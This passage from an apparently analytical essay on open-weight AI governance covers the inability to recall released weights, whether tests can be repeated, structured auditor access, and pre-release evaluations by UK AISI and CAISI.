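It is harder to find cases in which hobbyists' tests led a developer to change how an open model behaves with a vulnerable or malicious user. This may partly be because developers don't say what prompted a change. Such behavior is also much harder to fix than a template, which can be corrected by editing a few lines of text. Making a model less likely to encourage delusions usually means retraining it. NTIA expects outside audits to help mainly with a model's next version, which benefits future users but leaves the current version unchanged.

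### Copies that nobody can recall

Even a good correction to an open model reaches only the people who install it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive features of open models. Three help users: broader access, more room to customize, and the ability to run the model locally. The other two are that the developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor how people use it. Even if a website removes a file, people who have downloaded it can keep sharing it. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

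Microsoft and the other signatories of the 2026 letter acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that this lack of control is the main objection of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

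This weakens Zuckerberg's point about easy upgrades. A web browser or an operating system can install a security fix automatically, but a model file normally stays the same until its owner downloads a new one, which may be tens of gigabytes. Every compressed copy, fine-tune and merge also needs its own replacement. People whose model has an unintended fault have a reason to replace it, but someone who wants a model because its safeguards are weak will keep the old file.

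Meta also points out that Hugging Face and other companies have recently relied on open models to patch security holes in software. This is a real benefit of open weights, but it doesn't show that outsiders find faults in the models themselves, or that anybody can repair the copies in circulation.

The advocates' best reply is that a file's permanence also makes tests of it repeatable. A critic can rerun a test on the same file years later. If a company changes the model behind an API, as seems to have happened with Reflection, a user who reports a fault may find that it has disappeared without the company admitting it existed.

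Companies can make tests of their closed models easier to repeat by offering dated versions through an API, but they eventually withdraw these versions, and users have no checksum to confirm that a version hasn't changed. Open weights don't guarantee a repeatable result either, because the tester must also publish the questions, settings and software version, and few hobbyist rankings include all of these.

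Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the fault. When a small model has a bad chat template, keeping old copies does little harm and studying them is useful. When a model gives real help with a serious attack, outsiders may prove the danger but still be unable to do anything about the copies. Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA both recommend looking at marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. This is a sensible way to compare cases, but it requires measuring uplift, which home testers almost never do.

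### Access without public release

Auditors could examine a model's weights without a public release. NTIA describes structured access, in which a developer gives different people different levels of access and might, for example, share weights with vetted researchers but not the public. Casper and colleagues discuss how to do this safely. Auditors could run experiments on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at a secure site under a contract that limits what they may disclose.

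Interest in such arrangements extends beyond critics of open weights. In a report for the Mozilla Foundation, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) ask what minimum conditions for public scrutiny companies with closed models should meet. Zuckerberg proposes that leading developers give the US government intermediate versions of new models during training. His main aim is to let the government protect critical systems early, but officials could also review the models before the public has them.

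Structured access could give professional auditors much of what open weights offer. If it included the training data, auditors could also search that data for leaked test questions, which they cannot do with the weights alone. They could also look for dangerous abilities while the developer still has the only copy of the model and can retrain it or decide not to release it.

Private auditing would be a poor substitute for the checks that nobody commissioned. The developer, or a government, would decide who gets access and for how long, and might restrict what they could publish. An anonymous hobbyist such as DontPlanToEnd would be unlikely to qualify. A small startup with something to hide would have no reason to invite auditors, and checking an accusation of copying would require access to the weights of at least two companies' models, one of which might belong to a competitor. Even after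 a thorough private audit, the public would have to rely on the auditor's word, because outsiders could not repeat the tests.

A developer who intends to publish a model's weights can have evaluators test it first, as with Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested before its planned release. After the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can test the model too. Testing before release can prevent harm only if evaluators have enough time to finish and the developer is willing to delay the release if they find something serious.
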